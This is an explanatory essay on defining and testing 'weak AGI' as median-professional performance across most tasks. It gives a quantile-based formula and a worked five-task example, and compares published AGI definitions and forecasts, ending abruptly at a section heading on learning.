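# Defining and testing weak artificial general intelligence by the standard of professional work

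## What weak AGI means and what a testable definition must state

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives this as the common definition in an introductory note but adds that definitions vary. An early definition, from a 1997 paper on international security, describes systems that could be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In OpenAI's 2018 charter, the term means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

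Weak AGI is an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median person who does them for a living. This is a more modest target because it requires "most" tasks rather than "the vast majority", and only the skill of an ordinary practitioner. METR, by comparison, uses "AGI" for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last months.

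Weak AGI is still a high standard, because a system that met it would have a range that no person has. Nobody is at once a median tax accountant, a median radiologist and a median patent translator. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) places expert-level performance across a broad set of tasks somewhere between AGI and superintelligence, and describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. A median professional is presumably a bit less skilled than the paper's experts, but the point about range still applies.

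The sentence defining weak AGI describes it but can't yet be tested. An operational definition states what to measure and what result would meet the definition. For example, a heat wave could be defined as three consecutive days above 32 °C at the city's weather station. People may disagree with the choice of 32 °C, but those who check the same temperature record will agree on whether there was a heat wave by that definition.

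### Other uses of "weak"

The phrase "weak AGI" has no agreed definition, so writers who use it have to say which sense they mean. Many forecasters know it from Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where it means passing a short, fixed set of tests. This differs from the professional standard. A system could keep excellent books without passing every test, and passing them all would not guarantee that it was a good bookkeeper.

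In philosophy, "weak AI" has an older, unrelated meaning. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used it for the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally is a mind and understands things. He objected only to the strong view. To argue against it, he imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the person sends out answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's, but understands none of the Chinese. Weak AGI, as used here, concerns competence rather than understanding, so the room would meet a professional standard if its answers were as good as those of people who answer such questions for a living.

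### Why forecasters need a definition they can test

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model, Astra, and said that AGI may have arrived or be imminent. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, asked several researchers about this claim. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago with language models, because people could already ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than today's models do. Ben Goertzel, another early researcher, uses Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. They apply different measures of AGI and disagree very little about what Astra can do, so more test results would not bring them much closer together.

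Forecast dates also depend on the definition used. A 2023 survey of AI researchers estimated a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports that the survey defined this as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same survey's median date for "full automation of labor" was 2116. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" one. A forecaster who says 2027 and a researcher who says 2047 could agree on every fact of AI progress and give different dates because they are answering different questions.

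They may also be giving dates for different stages of the same development. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy. In their example, a computer scientist expects AGI by 2030 and an economist expects no major effect on labour until 2045, and both can be right.

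This argument has limits. The survey's 2047 estimate came from a question about tasks and its 2116 estimate from a question about occupations, but a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The 69-year gap looks more like people responding by feel to different wording than like a difference between two clear concepts. Sarma and colleagues also note that people in the same organisations, with the same data and definitions, reach very different conclusions. A testable definition removes one source of disagreement, so that what remains is about AI rather than the meaning of the term.

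Ordinary talk about weak AGI leaves out fairly predictable details. Aguilera Briones points out that "better than the average human" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. The definition's author must settle these details before seeing how any system performs, because an author who can adjust the task list afterwards can make it support any verdict. The definition must also allow some result to count as failure. Aguilera Briones argues that otherwise no result can count as a pass.

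### Tasks, benchmarks and percentiles

Weak AGI, as defined above, is a claim about tasks rather than occupations or jobs. A task is a piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as translating a contract or finding the fault in a program. An occupation is a category of work that many people share, such as translator or programmer, and it consists of many tasks. A job is one person's position with one employer, and it involves a particular mix of tasks, along with colleagues, deadlines, and responsibility when something goes wrong. Evidence about one of these does not always apply to the others. For example, a system might do nine in ten of a translator's tasks well and still be unable to hold a translator's job, if the tenth is phoning the client to find out what an ambiguous clause was supposed to mean.

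A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A benchmark score alone doesn't show how a system compares with professionals. A system that gets 80% of the items right on an accounting benchmark may do far better or far worse than a working accountant, and the only way to find out is to have accountants do the same items. Their performance, measured under stated conditions, is a human baseline.

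Percentiles turn such a baseline into a pass mark. The 90th percentile of a group is the score that 90% of its members do not exceed, and the median, or 50th percentile, is the score of the person in the middle. Suppose five bookkeepers make 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 errors on the same set of accounts. The median is 3 errors, but the average is 10 because one person made 40. If the pass mark were the average, a system could pass while making more errors than four of the five bookkeepers. Some scales of AI progress already use percentiles this way. In Levels of AGI, a scale that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults and "Expert" means at least the 90th.

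### The general form

With these pieces, one line covers a whole family of definitions. A system S qualifies if

Σ w(t) × 1[score of S on t ≥ Q_q(H_t)] ≥ p

where the sum Σ runs over every task t in the task set, the list of tasks on which the definition requires competence.

- w(t) is the weight of task t: how much it counts. The weights add up to 1. They might be equal, or follow the hours people spend on each task, or the wages they earn from it.
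- H_t is the comparison group for task t, meaning the scores of the people against whom the system competes on that task. The small t matters: translators set the bar for translation and accountants for tax returns.
- Q_q(H_t) is the score at quantile q of that group. A quantile is a percentile written as a fraction, so q = 0.5 gives the median and q = 0.9 the 90th percentile. This is the pass mark.
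- 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The system either reaches the pass mark on a task or it does not.
- p is the share of the total weight on which the system has to pass. It turns the word "most" into a number.

Scores have to run so that higher is better; where the raw measure is errors, one flips the sign.

Musser describes level of intelligence and generality, which people often confuse, as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In the formula, q determines the level, and the task set and p together determine the generality. The calculator meets any q on arithmetic but contributes almost nothing to the sum.

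The choice of comparison group also strongly affects how hard a task is to pass. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most such adults cannot translate a Japanese patent at all, so their median score on that task is close to zero and nearly any output exceeds it. The same task is hard when H_t is patent translators, yet both standards count as "human-level".

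*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a closely related formula. Its breadth condition is that the system's performance on a task drawn at random, with probabilities given by the weights, should meet a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. That probability equals the weighted share of tasks passed, so 1 − δ corresponds to p. The main difference is that Majumdar uses one threshold for all tasks, whereas a professional standard takes a separate one from each group of practitioners. Majumdar also sets eight other conditions, including that the system adapts within a task, carries learning over to new tasks and accurately estimates how likely it is to be right. The professional standard includes these only where the work requires them.

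Majumdar thinks "human-level" cannot serve as a definition because "human" picks out no definite group. Fixing the comparison group H_t answers that objection. Majumdar's second result is harder to answer: if a system passes some tasks and fails others, it qualifies under some task weights and not under others. The proof puts all the weight first on a task the system does well, then on one it does badly. The abstract claims that arbitrarily small changes of weight can overturn the verdict, but the proof needs a change larger than the tolerated share of failures. Flipping a verdict requires moving at least as much weight as the gap between the system's weighted share of passed tasks and the threshold p, so a small reweighting can overturn a pass only if the pass was narrow.

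### An example with five tasks

Take a definition with five tasks, q = 0.5 and p = 0.8. The scores, out of 100, are invented.

| Task | Weight | Median professional | System | Reaches the median? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a short contract | 0.15 | 78 | 88 | Yes |
| Fix a reported software fault | 0.25 | 60 | 81 | Yes |
| Prepare a small firm's tax return | 0.20 | 85 | 86 | Yes |
| Summarise a patient's record for a specialist | 0.25 | 74 | 70 | No |
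| Plan a week of delivery routes | 0.15 | 66 | 72 | Yes |

The system passes tasks with weights of 0.15, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, which add up to 0.75. That is less than 0.8, so it does not qualify, even though it matches or beats the median professional on four tasks out of five.

If every task instead has the same weight, 0.2, the share becomes 0.8 and the system qualifies, although its abilities have not changed. It would also qualify under the original weights if p were 0.7. Raising q makes qualifying harder. If the 90th-percentile professionals score 90, 78, 93, 88 and 80 on the five tasks, then at q = 0.9 the system passes only the software task, and its share under the original weights drops to 0.25.

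The yes-or-no rule ignores how far a score is above the median. In the table, a 21-point lead on the software task counts as a yes, and so does a one-point lead on the tax return. Small differences in grading can therefore change the result. If a stricter grader gave the tax return 84, the original share would fall from 0.75 to 0.55.

### Conditions outside the formula

The formula takes each score as given, but a score depends on how someone obtained it. A complete definition therefore needs side conditions.

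The first practical issues are time and cost. If a system matches a lawyer's memo only after three days of computing, at fifty times the lawyer's fee, it shows little more than that the task can be automated. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets an explicit cost limit. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of experts and skilled forecasters, and defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. In the terms above, q and p are both 0.9, but the system has to pass in each occupation separately, which is much stricter than a single sum over all tasks. The definition also uses professionals' 2025 performance as the comparison.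 Without a fixed date, the standard would keep rising as professionals work with AI.

A testable definition must state which tools people and AI systems may use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving both the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. The definition must also specify the AI system's harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. If the harness produces ten drafts and a person picks the best, the score partly reflects that person's judgment.

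A testable definition must also state how autonomous the system has to be. It can require the system to carry a task from the request to the finished result alone, or it can allow a person to prompt and correct it along the way. Aguilera Briones would accept either as testable. If the definition doesn't specify, a judge can't know whether to count a result that took an hour of prompting and correction.

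The last condition is whether one system must do all the tasks. Five specialised programs could each pass one task in the table and together have a share of 1, though none would exceed 0.25 alone. An employer buying results might not care, but the difference matters a good deal for a claim about general intelligence. It is also hard to distinguish one system from several, since current language models can already call on other programs where they are weak. One workable rule is to count something as a single system if it takes on all the tasks through the same interface and with the same settings, and no person chooses which part of it to use for each task.

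## Existing definitions that use a professional standard

For about two decades, people have defined machine intelligence by comparing machines with people at work. The general formula fits the seven definitions that come up often, but none of them gives a value for every term. Most give no value for p, several leave it unclear whose scores make up H_t, and nobody has attached a full list of tasks to any of them.

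### From paid jobs to most professions

The oldest of these definitions is the employment test, which Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 2005. He meant it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs would have to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and the fraction of those jobs they could perform "acceptably" would measure progress. He took his examples from a US job listing. The 22 that appear in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* include financial examiner, paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and hand packer. At least eight of the 22 are mainly manual, so a system without a body would fail more than a third of that sample, however intelligent it was. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He answered by asking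 what else they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

In the terms of the formula, the task set here is a list of whole jobs, equally weighted. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes a different version from the same article, in which human-level AI implies that machines could do most of the *tasks* people perform for pay. A machine that could do nine in ten of the tasks in every job would satisfy this version but not the first, because it could not do any whole job.

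"Acceptably" sets a pass mark that is probably lower than the median. Half of all working paralegals perform at or below the median, and most of them keep their jobs, so employers evidently accept their work. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, describes a way to make the test concrete by having machines sit vocational exams devised for a list of economically important jobs. For commercial driving, the exam would be the written and practical tests for a US licence. Anyone could check the result, but the standard would be too low for weak AGI, because nearly all professional lorry drivers have passed those tests and a machine that barely passed would match only the weakest of them.

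Nilsson also decided that machines need only be *able* to do the jobs, whether or not anyone has automated them. According to MIRI, his reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, just as the manufacture of buggy whips did. He didn't require one system to do everything. He wrote of "AI programs", in the plural, so a thousand programs with one job each would pass. He didn't want people to build AI that way, and the passage in Adams and colleagues argues for general-purpose systems that people could teach any of thousands of jobs. But he offered this as advice about how to reach the goal, not as a requirement of the test.

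Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, needed a shorter definition for a questionnaire they sent in 2012 and 2013 to about 550 people, most of them AI researchers. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a system able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". They wanted to define it by behaviour, and they coined a new name because respondents would have associated "artificial general intelligence" or "singularity" with particular groups. One expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human was.

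The complaint was fair, because the wording, read literally, requires almost no surgical skill: a typical human cannot operate on anyone. Most readers presumably take the typical human to be a typical member of the profession, as Sarma and colleagues do. On that reading, q is about 0.5 and H_t consists of practitioners, so the pass mark is the same as for weak AGI. The task set is harder, though, because it consists of whole professions and the wording does not exclude manual ones.

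Müller and Bostrom wrote that, in hindsight, they might have said whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. In the formula, this is a choice of weights. An economy might have ten professions, one of which employs 60% of all workers. A machine that masters only the nine smaller professions can do most professions but not the work of most people, so it would count as high-level machine intelligence only on the first reading. A machine that masters only the largest profession would count only on the second.

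The term "high-level machine intelligence" later acquired a second meaning. AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asked about a "refined definition" that changes "most" to "every", which raises p to 1, and also requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. The 2023 survey with the 2047 estimate used this version too. A machine that did 95% of professions as well as their typical members would meet the first definition but fail the second. The two are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues give the term one meaning in their summary and the other in their chapter on definitions. Anyone comparing the dates that surveys give for high-level machine intelligence therefore has to check which version the respondents saw.

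### The median human

In a 2023 magazine profile, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described AGI more loosely as the equivalent of "a median human that you could hire as a coworker". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* also reports that he said in 2022 that AGI could do anything you would be happy for a remote co-worker to do from behind a computer, including learning to be a doctor or a very competent coder.

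How hard this standard is to meet depends on the median human's prior training and experience. If H_t is the whole adult population, the standard for diagnosing a patient would be as easy to meet as the one for translating a patent in the earlier example. If H_t is working doctors, the phrase amounts to a professional standard. Altman's remarks about hiring and learning better fit a third group, ordinary people who have trained for the job.

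Daniel Miessler, who writes a technology newsletter, pointed out that a median person has an IQ of 100, while a solid programmer, attorney or scientist needs more than that, perhaps 120. He concluded that by "median" Altman meant a solid performer. The IQ figure is a guess, but the general point holds for any profession that selects its members. If medical schools choose the applicants most likely to become good doctors, then a random adult who went through the same training would probably end up below the median doctor. Random adults with that training are the group that best fits Altman's words, but nobody can measure how far below the median doctor they would score, because nobody sends a random sample of adults to medical school.

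Altman's version is stricter than weak AGI in another way, because he wants the AI system to learn the job after it starts, as a new co-worker does. A system that had every professional skill built in but couldn't learn anything more might meet a median-professional standard on today's tasks, but it would not fit Altman's description.

### Economic weights and time limits

Two definitions from 2023 cover parts of the formula that earlier ones left out. Tom Davidson built a model of how AI progress might speed up once AI systems contribute to AI research. The model needed a measure of capability that can rise gradually, so he used the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, that AI can do as well as a human professional.

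Davidson's scale is very nearly the left-hand side of the general formula. The comparison group is professionals, w(t) is economic value, and the sum rises from 0 to 1 as AI improves. Weak AGI is the point on this scale where one decides that "most" begins. The phrase "a human professional" leaves open whether the system has to match the median professional or merely a competent one.

Weighting tasks by economic value instead of hours makes a large difference to a system's score. Suppose people in a small economy spend 900 hours answering routine customer questions at $20 an hour, and 100 hours designing computer chips at $180 an hour. Answering questions takes up 90% of the hours but accounts for only half of the value, because the total pay for each task is $18,000. A system that can answer the questions but cannot design chips scores 0.9 if tasks are weighted by hours and 0.5 if they are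 weighted by value.

Economic weights should also come from a fixed year, before AI had much effect on the work. Once a machine can answer customer questions cheaply, the price of answering them falls, and so does that work's share of economic value. If the weights followed current prices, a system's score could fall because the system had lowered the price of the task it does best.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has a time t for the task. (Here t is a length of time, whereas in the general formula it stands for a task.) A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as answering questions about a short text or looking up a fact. A one-hour AGI would have to diagnose patients, give legal opinions and do most other tasks in office jobs. A one-day AGI would also have to negotiate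 business deals and review scientific papers, and a one-month AGI would have to supervise large projects. A one-year AGI would have to be better than experts at practically everything, because people can nearly always break a longer project into parts.

"Beats most human experts" sets q just above 0.5, with experts as the comparison group. Ngo thinks the exact level of expertise matters little as long as the comparison is with experts. Laypeople have so little practice at most tasks that "better than most humans at coding" hardly means anything. He doesn't specify how much computing power the system may use, because he expects that a system that can do a task can usually do it with little computing power.

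A tester would have to add a rule for matching tasks to time limits. An expert given one minute to write a legal opinion will write a very bad one, and a system could beat it without being any good at law. Ngo's examples avoid this problem because each task roughly fits its time limit. The tester could, for example, include a task in the one-hour set only if most experts can finish it properly within an hour.

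The definition of weak AGI sets no time limit on tasks, so its task set includes jobs that take a minute and jobs that take several months. A system that is excellent at tasks of up to a day and hopeless at longer ones will pass or fail depending on how much weight the long tasks have. Ngo's version has the advantage of showing the task length at which a system begins to fail.

### Levels of AGI

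Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI is the most developed of the seven, and its second level is the closest thing in the research literature to weak AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, the paper that introduced the scale, examined nine earlier accounts of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter. They then set out six principles for a good definition:

1. It concerns capabilities and not processes, so a system need not think like a person or be conscious.
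2. It covers both generality and performance.
3. It requires cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks add to a system's generality but are not necessary.
4. It concerns what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
5. It uses tasks that resemble things people value in real life, even if standard tests would be easier to score. Researchers call this ecological validity.
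6. It marks stages on the way to AGI instead of a single end point.

Most of these principles translate directly into the formula. The first means that only scores count. The second means that a definition needs a breadth rule as well as a pass mark, so Morris and colleagues don't count the chatbots of 2023 as AGI merely because they could attempt almost anything. The third and fifth restrict the task set. The fourth excludes legal and social obstacles, because banning AI from practising law would not make it any worse at legal work. The sixth replaces the single definition with a series in which q increases.

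The result is a grid with levels of performance as its rows and narrow and general systems as its two columns. Narrow systems do a clearly limited set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
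| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; the best language models, for short essays and simple coding | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo | None yet |
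| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. "Competent AGI" is therefore a system that performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think this level probably best matches many existing definitions of AGI. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at "Exceptional".

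The last column is out of date. The latest version of the paper, from September 2025, renames the fourth level but still dates the ratings to September 2023. In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), Todd cites the 2025 update as evidence that AI had still not reached the Competent level. The update can't support that claim, because the general systems it rates are the ones people were using in 2023.

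### What "skilled" means

Competent AGI differs from weak AGI in using skilled adults, rather than professionals, as its standard. Morris and colleagues explain that their percentiles refer to adults "who possess the relevant skill". For writing in English, they compare the system with adults who are literate and fluent in English. That excludes people who can't do the task at all, which avoids the problem with Altman's median human. But the comparison group still consists mostly of people who don't write for a living.

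The gap can be very large. If 100 fluent English speakers include five professional writers, and those five write better than everyone else, the median person in the group ranks about 50th and the median professional ranks third. A system that wrote better than 90 of the 100 would be an "Expert" writer on this scale but could still write worse than all five professionals.

For other tasks, the two standards are nearly the same. Almost everyone who can interpret a brain scan does so for a living, so the median skilled adult is about as good at it as the median professional. The standards differ more for skills that many people have but few use professionally, such as writing, driving, cooking, teaching a child to read, or planning a trip. A system that was strongest in everyday skills could therefore reach Competent AGI well before weak AGI.

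The paper's own example suggests that even a "skilled" standard is hard to apply consistently. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its images are better than most people are able to draw, which seems to compare it with the public. Under their rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw, and an Expert would have to match the top tenth of that group. DALL-E 2 might not have met that standard, since they say it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers.

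Todd takes "skilled" in the stronger sense. He argues that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers hire people who specialise in the job. This is a good argument for a professional standard, but "skilled" has a weaker meaning in Levels of AGI. Anyone who cites that paper for a claim about professionals should say that they have changed the comparison group.

### How many tasks, and which ones

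Morris and colleagues describe breadth in ways that don't quite agree. Their ratings depend on performance over "most" tasks. Later, in discussing a future AGI benchmark, they write that a system that passes "the majority" of it at some level can be assumed to have that level of generality. A few lines on, they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being consistently good at everything. They hesitate to set a fixed rule, such as 90%.

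So p in the formula could be anything from just over 0.5 to nearly 1. The imaginary system in the five-task example, which reached the median on tasks with 0.75 of the total weight, would be Competent under "most" but would fall well short of "a very high percentage". Morris and colleagues call the right proportion an open research question.

They also suggest a quick way to show that a system has not reached a given level of AGI, which is to find tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately. Taken strictly, this is a much harder standard, because a handful of failures would disqualify a system that passed thousands of other tasks. They probably mean common or important failures, since they also say that sufficiently specialised or atypical ones don't matter in practice. But a critic could still cite a short list of embarrassing failures, and a developer a high average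 score, and both could claim to be following the paper.

"Levels of AGI" doesn't provide a list of tasks. It calls for a wide range, including language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social understanding, creativity and learning. It leaves the list open because designing the benchmark is complex and should involve many organisations and disciplines, and because nobody could list everything that a general intelligence might do. It proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. This makes it harder for developers to train a system for the test, but tasks added after a forecast has been made could change what a system must do to meet the definition. A forecaster could specify in advance how tasks will be added and when additions will stop, even without knowing what the tasks will be.

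They also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. They suspect that metacognitive tasks might be, because no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. The general formula doesn't allow for compulsory tasks, since a high enough score elsewhere can always make up for a failure. One would have to require both that the weighted share reach p and that the system pass every task on a separate short list. If that list included learning new tasks, a system that did 95% of professional tasks well but couldn't learn a new one would fail.

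Morris and colleagues prefer to compare AI with people using the tools they really work with. For example, they would compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the driver it would replace. They use a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from AI as a tool to AI as a fully independent agent. Greater capability makes the higher steps on this scale possible, but people may prefer to keep a capable system in a limited role. Sarma and colleagues list Levels of AGI among the definitions that emphasise autonomous pursuit of goals, which is a little misleading because a system's level depends only on performance and generality. The definition does not specify how much prompting and correction a tester may provide.

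### Recent uses

By 2026 the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about advanced AI, was also using the median professional to define superintelligence. As Todd reports, a superintelligent system has to be twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, on nearly every cognitive task. Applying this definition requires a scale on which differences in performance have a definite size, whereas finding a median or another percentile only requires ranking people. Much professional work has no such scale. For example, it is fairly clear which of two legal briefs is better, but much less clear what a brief twice as far above the median would look like.

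The newest of the seven definitions, from November 2026, is in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). It takes AGI to mean an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, used this definition to assess Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, which he called "almost" AGI. He deliberately limited it to computer tasks, and points out that this excludes work with physical things, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

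Mollick's pass mark is the same as weak AGI's if "experts" means people who do the work for a living, because a system as good as most of them has reached their median. It is much harder to meet if the word means the leading people in a field. The task set is narrower than Altman's, because a remote co-worker spends a good part of the week dealing with other people.

In one of his own tests, Mollick used a different comparison group from the one in his definition. He had the model plan a small business and wrote that the result would have impressed him from a team of his MBA students at the end of a semester. Student work is a natural comparison for a professor, but his definition requires a comparison with plans by people who start businesses for a living.

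### The definitions compared

The seven definitions are most similar in their pass mark, which is at or near a median in five of them. They differ more in whose median they use and which tasks count. None includes a number for breadth, unlike the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's much stricter definition, which sets both q and p at 0.9.

| Definition | Task set | Weights | Comparison group (H_t) | Pass mark (q) | Breadth (p) |
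|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test, 2005 | Paid jobs, including manual ones; sample list only | Equal for each job | People who hold the job, by implication | "Acceptable" work | None; the fraction measures progress |
| High-level machine intelligence, Müller and Bostrom, survey of 2012–13 | Professions, including manual ones; no list | Open: by profession or by number of workers | "Typical human", probably a typical practitioner | About 0.5 | "Most" |
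| Altman's median human, 2022–23 | Anything a remote co-worker does at a computer | Open | Ordinary people, apparently after learning the job | 0.5 | "Anything" |
| Davidson's share of tasks, 2023 | Cognitive tasks | Economic value | Human professionals | Open | None; the share measures progress |
| Ngo's t-AGI, 2023 | Cognitive tasks; examples for each length of time | Open | Experts with a time limit | Just above 0.5 | "Most" |
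| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues, first version 2023 | Cognitive tasks, including learning; no list | Open | Adults who have the skill | 0.5 | "Most", but also "a very high percentage" |
| Mollick, 2026 | Intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer | Open | Human experts | About 0.5 | "Most" |

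## When a professional standard is the right choice, and what the other definitions measure

A professional standard measures whether AI can do the work that people now do for pay. Many people who ask about AGI instead want to know whether a machine has the mental abilities of a person, can learn, or is about to change the economy, and other definitions suit those questions better. Imaginary systems that would meet one definition and fail another show the differences most clearly.

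### The abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists built up the theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on other memory tests, the tests probably draw on a common ability.

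Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
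| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the tests, rather than someone with a degree. Plenty of graduates could not answer either the sample question about the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule or the one about contrapposto in Greek sculpture, and a typical graduate would presumably score well below 100%. GPT-5's 57% therefore does not mean that it was 57% as capable as a graduate, or that it outperformed 57% of people. In August 2026 the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no official score for a current system.

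The best argument for this definition is that it shows what a system lacks. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, which is why its users had to describe a project again in each new conversation. Developers can partly hide this gap by feeding the model very long documents, and a test of short tasks would miss it. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examined GPT-5's missing points one ability at a time. They thought ordinary engineering could probably close every gap except memory storage, which needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. A list of jobs that GPT-5 could and couldn't do would have helped much less with that forecast.

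A system with full marks could still fail a professional standard, like a bright new graduate at an accountancy firm who reads, reasons and remembers well but has never prepared a company's tax return. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and say that they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Conversely, a system could do almost all office work to a professional level by keeping notes in files, but score at most 90 because it can't store memories in the way the tests require. The tests also include repeating a rhythm and drawing circles quickly with a mouse, which few accountants need to do, and the system might lose more points on those.

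Aguilera Briones also points out that long use with people shows that testers can apply these tests consistently, but not that the tests measure the same ability in an AI system. Asking a person to repeat numbers backwards is informative because people who do it well tend to do well on other tasks that need working memory. A machine might repeat a thousand numbers perfectly and still lose track of a client's instructions. Professional tests are less prone to this problem because they use samples of the work itself.

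Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* has a different list of ten abilities, which includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). It criticises earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. In its own plan, testers give the system and a large sample of adults the same unpublished tasks for each ability. They then report the percentage of adults the system outperforms on each ability, without combining these percentages into a total.

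One profile it describes is a system above the median on all ten abilities. Few people would match that profile, although it sounds like an average person. If the abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be in the top half on all ten. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, so the true share is higher, but it would still be a minority.

So far the framework is mainly a plan. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests when it announced the framework in March 2026, because the largest gaps in testing were in learning, attention, metacognition, social cognition and planning-related abilities. The link to real work is also unproven. For example, the framework's researchers expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long projects, but they say this still needs empirical evidence. They also want companies to test a system on the work they intend to give it,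 which is close to what a professional standard does.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who also worked on the framework, has a simpler standard. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. This avoids the problem that the median person scores zero at translating patents, because the standard leaves out patent translation. But a system could pass without knowing any law, medicine or accounting. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another co-author of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, thinks Legg has lowered the standard. In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, he calls a similar wording a subtle redefinition of the term that he and Legg had discussed in public a year earlier.

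Legg's standard is very strict in one respect. After a system had passed all the typical tasks, teams of people with full access to its workings would spend months searching for weak points, and it would qualify only if they found none. A system that did every professional task superbly would still fail if it could not follow the plot of a children's film.

### The ability to learn

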